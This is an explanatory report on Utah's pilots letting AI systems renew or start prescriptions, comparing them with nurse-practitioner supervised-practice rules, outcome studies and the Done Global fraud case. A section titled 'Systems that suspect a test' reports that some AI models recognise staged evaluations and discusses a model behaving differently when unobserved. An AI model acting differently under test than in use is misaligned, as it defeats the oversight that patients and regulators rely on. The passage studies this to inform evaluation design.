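Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, published the best-known critique of the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026, before these results came out. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises it. Mello credits the state with meaningful safeguards, including physician review of the first 250 patients and a ban on using patients' data for other purposes. Some of her objections have held up better than others since then.

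Her first point, that little evidence about the system existed before launch, still looks correct. In its proposal, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its system and the clinician reached the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The study also tested a different task, since diagnosing a new complaint has little to do with noticing that a long-standing prescription is no longer safe.

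Mello also wrote that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state has since published the five-month results and begun the independent evaluation, so this objection is now much weaker. The state has recruited Mello, and the slides for the medical board list her among its healthcare AI advisers.

She pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. In May the office proposed deleting the waiver of malpractice claims, and Nolla's later contract forbids such disclaimers.

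Another worry is that patients who renew prescriptions through AI will see doctors less often. Physicians often let a prescription run out so that the patient has to come in, and they use the appointment to check for other problems. The limit on consecutive renewals partly addresses this worry. The pilot could measure whether Doctronic's patients see doctors less often, but the published results do not cover this.

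Finally, TechTarget reports her warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an AI system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's plans raise this concern. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, which the company left off the first formulary for safety. The agreement requires the office's written approval for changes to the proposal, and that requirement should cover a new class of drugs. Software changes are harder to oversee. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the system's training, but the phases are based on patient numbers and do not start again after an update.

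### Access to health records

Another common criticism is that Doctronic's system decides without the patient's medical record. It uses what Surescripts holds and what the patient reports. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require more information.

The memorandum first lists what a full record would add: laboratory results, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses, notes from a recent hospital stay, and reactions to drugs. For instance, a patient taking a common type of antidepressant might not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, though it matters for someone on that drug. A clinic would find the lisinopril patient's potassium and kidney results in the record.

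The office argues that ordinary renewals often happen without this information. Emergency doctors may know only what the patient tells them. Covering clinicians approve queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring full records from Doctronic alone would hold it to a higher standard than several competitors.

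The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know the customer. Past records also help most with long-term illness, which is the focus of Doctronic's pilot.

The office considered three options. The strictest would have let Doctronic renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or, failing that, after the patient had a free video visit with one of its clinicians. The middle option requires Doctronic to recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit and, if the patient declines, to record why. The third would have left the rules as they were. The office chose the middle option because it feared that the strict version would shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and because it wanted data on why patients decline.

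The choice is defensible, but some of the office's reasoning is weak. People without a regular doctor could meet the strict option's requirement with the free video visit, so that option would exclude only those who refused the visit or could not manage it. The office also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal in phase one, but that protection ends when phase two begins.

The formulary does not support the office's main argument, which is that it already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a record would add little for the rest. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that the kidneys clear. The office itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and to blood-pressure drugs cleared this way. Later in the same memorandum, it proposes requiring a blood test on file for chlorthalidone, which is also on the list.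 The five-month results also count against the argument, because laboratory results were among the things physicians wanted when they hesitated over a renewal.

The slides for the medical board list better requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot, without spelling out their terms.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion Health's agreement as narrower than Doctronic's. The system may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. It stops and refers the patient to a clinician if there are signs of suicidal thinking, mania or severe side effects, if the patient is pregnant, or if the patient asks.

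Legion also has minimum agreement rates, which Doctronic's contract lacks. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement rate with its first reviewers was 91%, and the more generous figure of 97% would also miss Legion's first minimum.

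To meet these strict thresholds, Legion's system may have to agree with its reviewer far more often than another physician would. If the state is right that Doctronic's reviewers agree with the AI about as often as with each other, two physicians may differ on about one renewal in ten. Legion's system could reach the thresholds because psychiatric maintenance drugs are a narrow field and the hard stops remove many of the difficult cases, or because a busy reviewer approves nearly everything. The agreement rate would be the same either way, so an independent check of the reviewers matters more as the threshold rises. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* credits the pilot agreement with a clearer audit structure but considers the wider criticism of Utah's approach unanswered.

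Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its system is allowed to start a treatment. Adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne submit photos of their face and answer clinical questions, and the system selects from treatments the state has already approved, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid applied to the skin. It is not allowed to order pills. It blocks or escalates cases where the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

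According to the office's FAQ, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To move on, the system needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". Physicians then review prescriptions weekly after the system has issued them, and later audit at least 10% each month. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages differently. One physician reviews prescriptions for 100 patients in the first stage, the second covers 500 patients with daily review, and the third uses weekly samples. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because 100 patients are unlikely to produce hundreds of cases. The FAQ describes the stages in general terms, so the ASCO AI in Oncology figures, which are specific to Nolla, may be closer to the terms of its contract.

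| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start and renew acne treatments for the skin |
| Review before dispensing | 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Agreement rate needed | None stated in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

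The pilot with the most freedom has the lowest pass mark. One reason could be that acne often has several reasonable treatments, so two competent physicians may choose differently without either being wrong. The drugs are also unlikely to cause serious harm. Nolla says that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which would narrowly exceed the pass mark.

Under Nolla's rules, if a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and physicians must go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's contract also requires the company to report harm, but it does not automatically reinstate physician review of every prescription.

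### Where the pilots stand

Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported on 6 October that the state had approved three new pilots whose systems could eventually work without human review. One is Nolla's, which runs until 5 October 2027. In the other two, August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, which involves no drugs. Neither had begun by 8 October. The state has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals.

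No pilot is known to have reached phase two. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its launch, when Fierce Healthcare described the next phase as a check on 10% of cases. The contract, however, requires physicians to examine every renewal in phase two.

Doctronic's first term ended in late October 2026. On 24 October the office's FAQ still described continuation as a decision the office had yet to make, and no later announcement of an extension or closure has been found. If the office let the agreement lapse, Doctronic had 30 days to submit a final report covering any injuries, lawsuits and complaints.

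The office also had to report to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November on its findings, its current agreements and any laws it recommends. The 2026 report is the first that could draw on results from AI prescribing, but its conclusions on the pilots are not publicly known either.

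## Exams and supervised practice before independence

Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions without prior review only after physicians have checked a set number of its cases. A person who wants to prescribe independently must complete accredited training, pass a national exam and, in many states, practise under supervision for a time. Training and exams are broadly similar across the country, but supervised periods vary widely, and legislators set their length mostly by bargaining.

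### Training and the national exam

Florida's entry rules are typical. According to Florida's *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2020), a nurse practitioner needs a registered nurse's licence, a master's degree in a clinical nursing specialty and current certification from a national body. That body must require a formal training programme before candidates take its written exam. The California Board of Registered Nursing also relies on national certification, so a nurse can use the same exam to qualify in either state.

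Training before the exam is less uniform. The American Medical Association's *Scope of Practice*, part of the association's campaign against independent practice by non-physicians, quotes a study that found "gaps and inconsistencies" in what students learn at different programmes. In 2022 a national task force raised the minimum for nurse practitioner students from 500 to 750 supervised clinical hours. NCC, which runs the exams for neonatal and women's health nurse practitioners, will require 750 hours with real patients from anyone who graduates after 2029. The National League for Nursing's *NLN Responds to National Task Force on Quality Nurse Practitioner Education* (2022) objects that the task force cited no evidence for how many hours competence takes. It adds that the studies showing good results for nurse practitioners come from a system that required 500.

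### Supervised practice in five states

After the exam, state rules diverge. The first four rows below cover nurse practitioners, and the last covers psychologists.

| State | Supervised period | Other conditions | What independence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | More than 3,600 hours | Written agreement with a physician until then | The nurse's specialty, until July 2030 |
| California | Three full-time years or 4,600 hours, in California | National certification | Hospitals, clinics and similar settings; anywhere after three more years |
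| Florida | 3,000 hours within the past five years | Extra courses, clean disciplinary record | Primary care |
| Wisconsin | 3,840 hours in the advanced role | Another 3,840 hours as a registered nurse; at least 24 months for each block | Most practice, apart from some invasive pain treatment |
| New Mexico | Two years and at least 50 patients | One-to-one supervision, then an outside review of charts | Drugs for mental disorders |

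Under the New York Education Law's *Definition of practice of nursing*, the physician who signs a new nurse practitioner's agreement must review the nurse's patient records at least every three months. If the two disagree about a diagnosis or treatment, the physician's view prevails unless the agreement provides otherwise. Legislators have repeatedly extended the exemption for experienced nurses. Ehrhardt and Fader (2024), in *NYS Maintains Independent Practice Authority for NPs*, reported an extension to July 2026, and the current text runs to July 2030. If the exemption lapses, even nurses with 3,600 hours will need a documented relationship with a physician or hospital, and the physician's view will prevail in disputes they cannot resolve.

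The second step of California's law, AB 890, takes three years of work in the settings that the first step opens, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A physician or an already independent nurse practitioner signs a form to confirm the first period. *Board explains new transition-to-practice attestation*, Citizen Portal's summary of a nursing board meeting, reports that the signer confirms only that the applicant completed the time, not that she is competent. If the summary is right, the first period can end without anyone formally judging whether she prescribes well.

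Florida Statutes' *Autonomous practice by an advanced practice registered nurse* (2025) requires 3,000 hours of practice under a physician's supervision, though hours spent teaching students in a clinic can count. It also requires recent graduate courses in pharmacology and in distinguishing between similar diseases, plus five years without disciplinary action. In Wisconsin, according to a legislative memo in the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Board of Nursing Rules Committee* (2026), the supervising physician or dentist must be immediately available and accept responsibility for the nurse's actions. The same Wisconsin law exempts midwives from the supervised hours.

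New Mexico's scheme for psychologists has the most checks. Before treating anyone independently, a psychologist must complete postdoctoral training in psychiatric drugs, an 80-hour practicum in clinical assessment, and a 400-hour practicum with at least 100 patients, and must pass a national exam. The psychologist then receives a conditional certificate. The New Mexico Board of Psychologist Examiners' *Application Procedures* (2024) requires about four hours a month of one-to-one supervision for two years, a period that cannot be shortened. A primary supervisor may take on at most three psychologists and may not be a relative or have a conflict of interest. At the end, the supervisor must certify that the two of them discussed the patients' charts.

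The New Mexico Board of Psychologist Examiners' *Prescription Certificate* (2006) then requires a chart review, which the nurse practitioners' rules do not. Three reviewers from at least two professions, none of whom supervised the applicant, read at least ten of her charts, chosen at random. They look for allergies, laboratory tests, correct doses, a follow-up plan and contact with the patient's other clinicians. An applicant who falls short has up to six months to fix the problems, and after three unsuccessful reviews she must retrain.

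Ten charts is a small sample. If one chart in ten had a serious gap, a random ten would include none of those charts about 35% of the time. The design is still better than counting hours, because people with no stake in the supervision review the work itself.

### Where the hour counts came from

In Wisconsin, the length of supervised practice required before independence was a matter of political negotiation. The Wisconsin Examiner's *A bill to give some nurses greater autonomy* reports that the 2023 bill initially required 3,840 hours, or about two years, of work with a physician or dentist. The bill's author raised this to 5,760 hours, or three years, to move closer to the governor's position. The governor and the doctors' groups wanted four years, two of them after the nurse had qualified for the advanced role, but the bill's author refused. At a hearing, one legislator suggested that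 the nurses accept four years now and ask for fewer later. The governor vetoed the bill.

The 2025 law requires the four years of experience that doctors had wanted, divided into 3,840 hours of practice under a physician and 3,840 hours of ordinary nursing. *Evers signs bill that enables nurses with advanced credentials to practice independently* (Gunn, 2025) describes this as an increase in supervision. The total did increase, but the hours under a physician fell from 5,760 in the vetoed bill to 3,840. Many applicants will have finished the nursing hours before they started graduate school.

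Other states have changed their supervised-practice requirements just as readily. Florida's House passed a bill in 2019 that would have required 2,000 hours, but the state enacted 3,000 a year later. Virginia cut its period from five years to two, and Delaware dropped its 4,000-hour requirement in 2021. The California Health Care Foundation's *Transition to Practice for California's Nurse Practitioners* (2021) reported requirements that year ranging from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas. The foundation's *Transition-to-Practice Period for Nurse Practitioners* (2022) counted 30 states besides California that allowed independent practice. Sixteen of them required no supervised practice first, and eight required 2,400 hours or less.

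California's law treats 4,600 hours as an alternative to three full-time years, but three years would be 6,000 hours at the 2,000 hours a year that the foundation uses for conversions.

Speight and Scott (2021), in *Help or hindrance*, trace the spread of supervised practice periods since 2010 to compromises in which some state physician groups accepted eventual independence in return for a delay. AANP, which opposes the requirements, also calls them political compromises.

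### Whether longer periods improve care

Speight and Scott found no earlier study of the effects of these laws. They surveyed 114 nurse practitioners at a conference, so their study measured opinion. About 59% thought the supervised periods helped new graduates become competent and 52% thought they made practice safer, but 60% thought they limited patients' access to care. Among those who had worked under such a rule, 58% said they had protected time with their supervisor only sometimes, rarely or never. A state can therefore count thousands of hours as supervised practice even if the nurse practitioner received little supervision.

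The California Health Care Foundation's 2021 brief concluded that the evidence did not show that supervised practice periods improved care, and AANP wrote in 2025 that no evidence supported them. Both sources lean towards independence, since a nursing professor wrote the brief and AANP lobbies for the profession. But supporters of the periods have not supplied the missing evidence either. The American Medical Association's point about uneven training supports checking new graduates, but it does not favour 3,600 hours over 1,000.

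Supervision may still be useful despite the absence of studies. *Competency-Based Health Professions Education in Evolution*, a review of training that lets students advance when they are ready, reports broad evidence that some graduates are unprepared to work unsupervised while others are competent early. A fixed period of supervision is therefore too short for some graduates and too long for others. NCSBN's *Transition to Practice Study Results*, on newly qualified nurses, recommends programmes of 9 to 12 months with a trained mentor and dedicated time for feedback. Most of the state laws barely regulate what happens during the supervised hours, including mentoring and feedback.

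The laws may also make physician agreements more common even after nurse practitioners finish the required period of supervised practice. In AANP's survey data, 54% of nurse practitioners have a physician agreement in full-practice states that require such a period, against 32% in those that don't. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, the figures are 49% and 38%. In the states that require a period, some of the nurse practitioners with agreements are still completing their hours, but about three-quarters said their employer required the agreement.

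Researchers could get better evidence from Delaware by comparing the prescribing of nurses who qualified just before and just after the state dropped its 4,000-hour requirement.

### Counting an AI system's cases

A regulator learns less from an AI system's exam score than from a nurse's. Language models began passing written medical licensing exams in 2023, and some of the questions may have been in their training data. A nurse who passes has also spent hundreds of hours with patients and learned skills that the exam doesn't test. Hours of practice are even weaker evidence of competence for software, which gains no experience from them unless its developer retrains it. The remaining evidence is the system's record on actual cases, which Utah's phases count.

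A longer clean record is stronger evidence of a low error rate. Suppose physicians review *n* renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

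| Reviewed cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows match the number of cases that physicians review in the early phases of Legion Health's pilot. A perfect record over 250 cases rules out a system that often makes serious errors, but a system that made one in every 100 renewals would still have an 8% chance of getting through all 250 without any. If physicians found one serious error, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases.

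The same arithmetic applies to agreement rates. A system that passes Legion's first threshold with the maximum of four disagreements in 250 cases could still have a long-run disagreement rate of about 3.6%, and a system with a long-run rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises that a system that misses a benchmark will not advance. That is the right rule, but a sample this small will let some weak systems through.

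### Agreement is not the same as safety

A reviewing physician who sees the same incomplete file as the software can agree with a wrong decision. Suppose the lisinopril patient's potassium has been rising, but neither the software nor the physician has seen a recent blood test, so both approve the renewal. Three weeks later he is in hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm, and the pilot's records still list his case as an agreement.

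An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A system can pass Legion's first threshold with four disagreements that would each have put a patient in hospital, yet fail it with five about whether to ask for a routine check-up. Regulators could grade each disagreement by the harm it might cause and set a much lower limit for the dangerous ones. They could also have physicians decide before seeing the software's answer, since people tend to go along with a recommendation they have already seen.

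A renewal pilot would still need to follow up its patients. It could track them for four weeks, as the California abortion study did, using hospital records and a message to each patient. Drug harms are often hard to trace to one renewal, so the pilot would also need a comparison group of similar patients whose clinics renewed their drugs in the usual way.

### One fault, many patients

Every copy of an AI model has the same faults, whereas nurses' faults mostly differ. Suppose 100 nurses each renew 10,000 prescriptions, and each nurse has a 1% chance of a blind spot that harms one patient in every 100. On average, one nurse has the blind spot and harms about 100 patients. If one AI system with the same 1% chance of the same blind spot handles all million renewals, the average is still 100 patients, but there is a 99% chance that the blind spot harms nobody and a 1% chance that it harms 10,000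 people.

If the fault affects only people on a drug combination found in one in 2,000 patients, 250 test cases have an 88% chance of including none of them. A million renewals would include about 500. The 3/*n* formula gives no assurance about those 500 people, because it applies to the average patient in the test.

It is also harder to notice that something is wrong when a single system makes all the decisions. A clinic can see that one nurse's patients have more problems than her colleagues' patients, but it would have nobody to compare the system with. Regulators would need to keep some comparable patients on ordinary renewals as a baseline.

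One advantage of shared faults is that the company can correct or switch off every copy at once when someone finds the problem, whereas a lesson one nurse learns reaches other nurses slowly, if at all.

### Systems that suspect a test

Anyone who supervises a new prescriber before independence assumes that good conduct under observation will continue afterwards. People sometimes behave worse once they are no longer observed, and some AI models now show signs of recognising tests. When developers and outside evaluators put recent models through staged scenarios meant to reveal misbehaviour, some models write in their reasoning that the situation may be a test. This written reasoning may not fully explain a model's behaviour, so a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

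A model that detects signs of a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. But if it did, its error rate in the test would differ from its error rate in use, and adding test cases would not remove the difference. The 3/*n* bound would then apply only to the error rate in the test.

The worry is smaller for a renewal service than for a staged scenario. A real patient's request contains the same information whether or not a physician reviews it before it goes to the pharmacy, as long as the company doesn't mention the review in the software's instructions. Random audits add protection because nothing in the request shows whether the renewal will be checked. A nurse in supervised practice, however, knows she hasn't finished her required hours.

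### Testing on more cases than a person could see

The strongest reply for AI is that a company can quickly test software on 30,000 renewals, which nobody could do with a nurse. A nurse practitioner who saw two patients an hour for the 3,600 hours New York requires would see 7,200 patients. Even if she made no serious error and somebody checked every case, the upper bound on her error rate would be about 1 in 2,400. In practice, the physician reviews her records every three months.

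A health system could also test the software on 30,000 past renewals, withholding each patient's later history, and compare its decisions with what happened next. Running the software would probably cost little compared with paying physicians to mark its decisions. If they spent five minutes on each case at $150 an hour, the marking would cost $375,000. The Pentagon spent $610,000 training each psychologist to prescribe, whereas a single test covers every copy of the software.

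Old cases contain only what a clinic recorded, so they cannot show how the patient would have answered the AI's own questions, or what would have happened if the software had refused a renewal that the clinic approved. Developers can fill some of these gaps with simulated patients, but an artificial conversation is the kind of test that a model is most likely to recognise.

A better second step is to run the system silently alongside a working clinic. It interviews real patients and records a decision, while the clinic makes its own decision as usual and gives that one to the patient. A large health system could collect 30,000 such cases without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes.

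No state demands this of nurses, but it is fair to demand it of AI because more depends on each approval. The acceptable error rate should be about the same for both, since a 1-in-1,000 error rate poses the same risk to an individual patient whoever makes the error. But a mistaken approval of a widely used system could reach a million people. Spread over a million renewals, the cost of finding out beforehand is less than 40 cents each.

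## Physician supervision and what happens when it is removed

In the 23 states that AANP classes as reduced or restricted practice, nurse practitioners are usually required to have a physician involved in their work indefinitely. The theory is that a physician who regularly reviews someone else's prescribing will catch mistakes and prevent further ones. Utah's later phases, in which physicians audit a sample of an AI system's renewals, rely on the same theory. States have dropped the requirement for nurse practitioners at different times, so economists have been able to check what changed afterward.

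### What a collaborative agreement contains

A collaborative agreement names the two parties and sets out which patients the nurse practitioner may treat and what she may prescribe. It usually also says what percentage of her charts the physician will review, or how often he will review them. Suppose the agreement says 10% and she sees 80 patients a week. The physician reads eight charts, which takes 40 minutes at five minutes each. If he has six such agreements, the reading takes four hours a week, which is why some states cap the number of people one physician may supervise. Agreements may also require regular meetings, limit how far away the physician may work, or oblige him to be reachable whenever she is seeing patients. The two of them negotiate any fee.

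Chart review nearly always happens after the patient has left with the prescription. It can shorten the harm from a mistake and may teach the nurse practitioner something, but it can't stop the first wrong prescription.

Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a libertarian law firm that campaigns against licensing restrictions, sorts the states into five groups by when they require an agreement with a physician. One group requires it for any practice and another only for prescribing. Two more groups phase out one or the other requirement, and the last requires no agreement. A few states also treat nurse-midwives differently from nurse practitioners.

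States that require a physician's involvement in nurse practitioner prescribing differ in the powers they give the physician. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2017) compares three southern states. In Georgia, a nurse practitioner may prescribe only if a physician delegates the authority in a written protocol agreement. South Carolina requires nurse practitioners to maintain a written collaborative agreement to prescribe. Virginia made prescribing part of the work of a patient care team, though since 2018 experienced nurse practitioners have been able to leave that arrangement. New York's rule for newer nurse practitioners is more specific than any of these descriptions and sets how often the physician must review records.

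### What agreements cost

Much of the evidence on cost comes from individual accounts. Latasha Reed-Conley, a nurse practitioner in the Kansas City area, told Flatland's *Kansas joins 25 other states by expanding access to nurse practitioners* that nurse practitioners there paid $10,000 a year in fees for their agreements with physicians. Physicians often set the terms, and she could not work until she found one willing to sign. If she saw 16 patients a day for 230 days a year, $10,000 would come to about $2.70 a visit. A busy clinic could absorb that, but the fee would be a much heavier burden for a nurse practitioner opening a part-time clinic in a small town, who might also struggle to find a physician at all.

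*Enhancing Psychiatric Mental Health Nurse Practitioner Practice* drew on interviews with 94 people, including nurse practitioners, psychiatrists, agency directors and nursing board staff, and found similar complaints. In states that require supervision, nurse practitioners and agency leaders described the expense of obtaining it and the paperwork to document it. Some employers also imposed limits that the law did not require.

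Supervision requirements also make a nurse practitioner's ability to practise depend on the supervising physician remaining available. Alexander and Schnell cite anecdotal reports of nurse practitioners who had to move or stop practising because their physician had moved, retired or died. Their patients then lost a clinician for reasons unrelated to the quality of that clinician's work.

A fee also gives the supervising physician a reason not to review prescribing too closely, because a prescriber he criticises can take her $10,000 to another physician. An AI company that hires the physicians who review its system creates the same problem.

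### States that dropped the requirement

Most studies of these reforms use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of adults who had a checkup rises from 66% to 71% in a state that ends supervision, and from 65% to 67% in states that keep it. The difference between the two increases, three percentage points, is the estimated effect of the reform. This estimate is valid only if the share would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the reform.

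*Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) makes this kind of comparison for eight states: Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Maryland, North Dakota, Vermont and Washington. The Journalist's Resource's *Nurse practitioners help fill primary care gaps* reports the study's main results. In the two years after independence, the chance that an adult had had a checkup in the past year rose by 3.3 percentage points, the number of adults who rated their care as excellent rose by 8.6%, and emergency visits for conditions that a clinic can manage fell by 11.6%. Traczynski and Udalova attribute the gains to lower administrative costs for nurse practitioners and physicians, and to patients needing less time and effort to get care.

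Alexander and Schnell studied prescribing more directly. They tracked which states let nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician in each month from 1990 to 2014, and compared this with surveys and death records. Independent prescribing reduced the time people spent in poor mental health by 0.17 days a month, or about two days a year, which is 5% of the average. Deaths related to mental health also seemed to fall, but the national estimate was imprecise. The results were clearer in underserved counties, where psychiatrists were scarce. There, these deaths fell by a further 11% of their average and suicides by a further 7%.

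Prescription records from 2006 to 2014 suggest why deaths fell. Use of antidepressants and antipsychotics rose most among people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Opioid prescriptions also rose. Alexander and Schnell's measure of deaths includes overdoses, so the overall fall means the benefits outweighed any extra opioid deaths, though there may have been some. A state could reasonably read the study as support for independent prescribing of most drugs, with tighter limits on opioids.

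In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used insurance claims and found that stricter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine checkup, by 3–16%. Nurse practitioners earned more where they had more independence, and physicians earned less, which helps explain why the two professions argue about it. The study found no evidence of an effect on measures that might reflect quality or safety.

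Later work has mostly found similar results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours independent practice, summarises a September 2025 study in the *Journal of Health Economics* covering 22 states from 2010 to 2019. Full practice authority reduced avoidable hospital stays for diabetes and other chronic conditions. The remaining stays were longer on average, presumably because the less sick patients avoided hospital. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found that parents rated their children's health more highly after a reform.

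Other studies found little effect. NCSBN (2024) lists one by Stange, in which prescribing authority had minimal effect on use of care, prescriptions or prices, and one by Groover, in which it reduced prescriptions by 8%. NNPEN, an advocacy group for nurse practitioners, describes a 2017 study of health centres by researchers at George Washington University, in which state independence for nurse practitioners made no statistically significant difference to any of the three quality indicators.

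### A less favourable study

The recent result most awkward for supporters of independence comes from *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025), which used a national household survey to study 14 states that granted nurse practitioners full practice authority between 2011 and 2019. People with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to nurse practitioners, a 46% increase. These are the sickest patients, the group opponents of independence worry about most.

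Diagnoses also rose, and healthier people became 2.2 percentage points more likely to be diagnosed with arthritis. Yet this group rated their own physical health 0.61 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their mental health 0.50 points lower. Emergency visits rose by 0.01 to 0.02 a year, and hospital admissions did not clearly change. Nurse practitioners prescribed more drugs after the reforms, and Ahn found limited evidence that they followed antibiotic guidelines.

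These declines are small, and Ahn says they are not clinically substantial. People may also feel worse because they have just learned they have a disease. But no one can rule out overdiagnosis or poor treatment using these data. The survey doesn't separate nurse practitioners from registered nurses, and some patients who saw a nurse practitioner in an office probably reported seeing a doctor.

Ahn's study and Traczynski and Udalova's measured different kinds of emergency visits in mostly different states, which may be why their results seem to contradict each other. Ahn counted all emergency visits, while Traczynski and Udalova's 11.6% fall was in visits for conditions a clinic could have handled. Only North Dakota and Vermont are in both sets of states. Ahn also counts several states, including New York and Virginia, as fully independent even though they required new nurse practitioners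 to work under a physician for a period.

### What the studies leave out

The studies measure the effect of ending a legal requirement, not of ending supervision itself. Employers can still require agreements after the law changes. If a physician had only been signing a form once a year without reading any charts, the reform removed a fee and a signature. Patients' care would not change, and a study would correctly find that ending the requirement did no harm, but it would not show what happens when active supervision ends.

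There is reasonably good evidence that dropping the supervision requirement doesn't do large harm and probably improves access, especially where doctors are scarce. The evidence on careful review is much weaker, because none of these studies measured how carefully the physicians had been reviewing. There is also little evidence about individual prescriptions. If a nurse practitioner missed one dangerous interaction in every 5,000 prescriptions, a survey of how people rate their health would not detect it.

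These studies are a reason not to assume that mandatory review of AI systems makes patients safer. But they are weak evidence that an AI system would be safe without review, because the nurse practitioners in these states had all treated patients in training and could phone a colleague about a worrying case, whether or not the law required it.

### Supervision in name only

The Done Global case shows that a clinician's signature can mean very little. The California company sold diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and prescriptions for stimulants such as Adderall, a Schedule II drug. The account below comes from the IRS's announcement of the sentences, *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026).

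The company spent more than $40 million on social media advertising to attract patients, who paid a monthly subscription. It capped the first appointment at half the length of a typical examination and pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD and prescribe stimulants even when they disagreed. After that, an "auto-refill" feature generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a prescriber signed the prescription on that basis. Some clinicians earned up to $60,000 a month for signing a prescription every 30 seconds. The company refused to hire or fired clinicians who would not comply, and it did not let clinicians discharge patients.

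Some patients went years without seeing anyone. Refills continued while patients were in involuntary psychiatric care, and in some cases after they had died. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn the company to stop prescribing to their children. David Brody, the clinical president, wrote prescriptions for 394,324 pills for 6,559 members without evaluating any of them or opening their records. He said each refill took him 30 seconds.

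In November 2025 Brody and the founder, Ruthia He, were convicted of conspiracy to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distributing them and conspiracy to commit health care fraud. The scheme distributed more than 37 million pills. The fraud consisted of false statements to insurers, which paid out more than $12 million. Ruthia He was also convicted of conspiring to obstruct justice, after deleting documents and moving staff onto apps with disappearing messages. On 7 July 2026 the court sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

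*When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, by the law firm AGG, warns other companies that prosecutors may treat subscriptions, automated refills, pay arrangements and limits on appointments as evidence that executives knew the prescriptions were improper. None of those features is illegal in itself, and several would be sensible in a service that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets.

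A licensed clinician approved every one of Brody's prescriptions, so an inspector who checked only for approval would have found nothing wrong. The inspector would also have needed to check how long each approval took, whether the clinician had opened the record, and how often he refused. A company that runs an AI renewal service could log all three automatically, and a state could make the logs a condition of its agreement. Done's case is extreme, since the people in charge wanted the checking to fail. But a tired physician with a long queue can approve renewals just as quickly without bad intent.

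### Reviewing 10,000 renewals a day

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 renewals a day and a physician needs three minutes to check one properly. Checking them all takes 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 physicians. Checking a 10% sample takes 50 hours, or six or seven physicians. At $150 an hour, full review costs $75,000 a day, or $7.50 a renewal, while the sample costs 75 cents a renewal averaged over all 10,000. At Brody's speed, about 30 seconds a renewal, full review would take only 83 hours, so a company under pressure to save money could do it by rushing the reviews.

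Reviewing a 10% sample costs much less than reviewing every renewal, but it serves a different purpose and does little to protect individual patients. Suppose there are 10,000 renewals a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. The sample will include, on average, one of the ten errors, and the other nine patients will take the drug.

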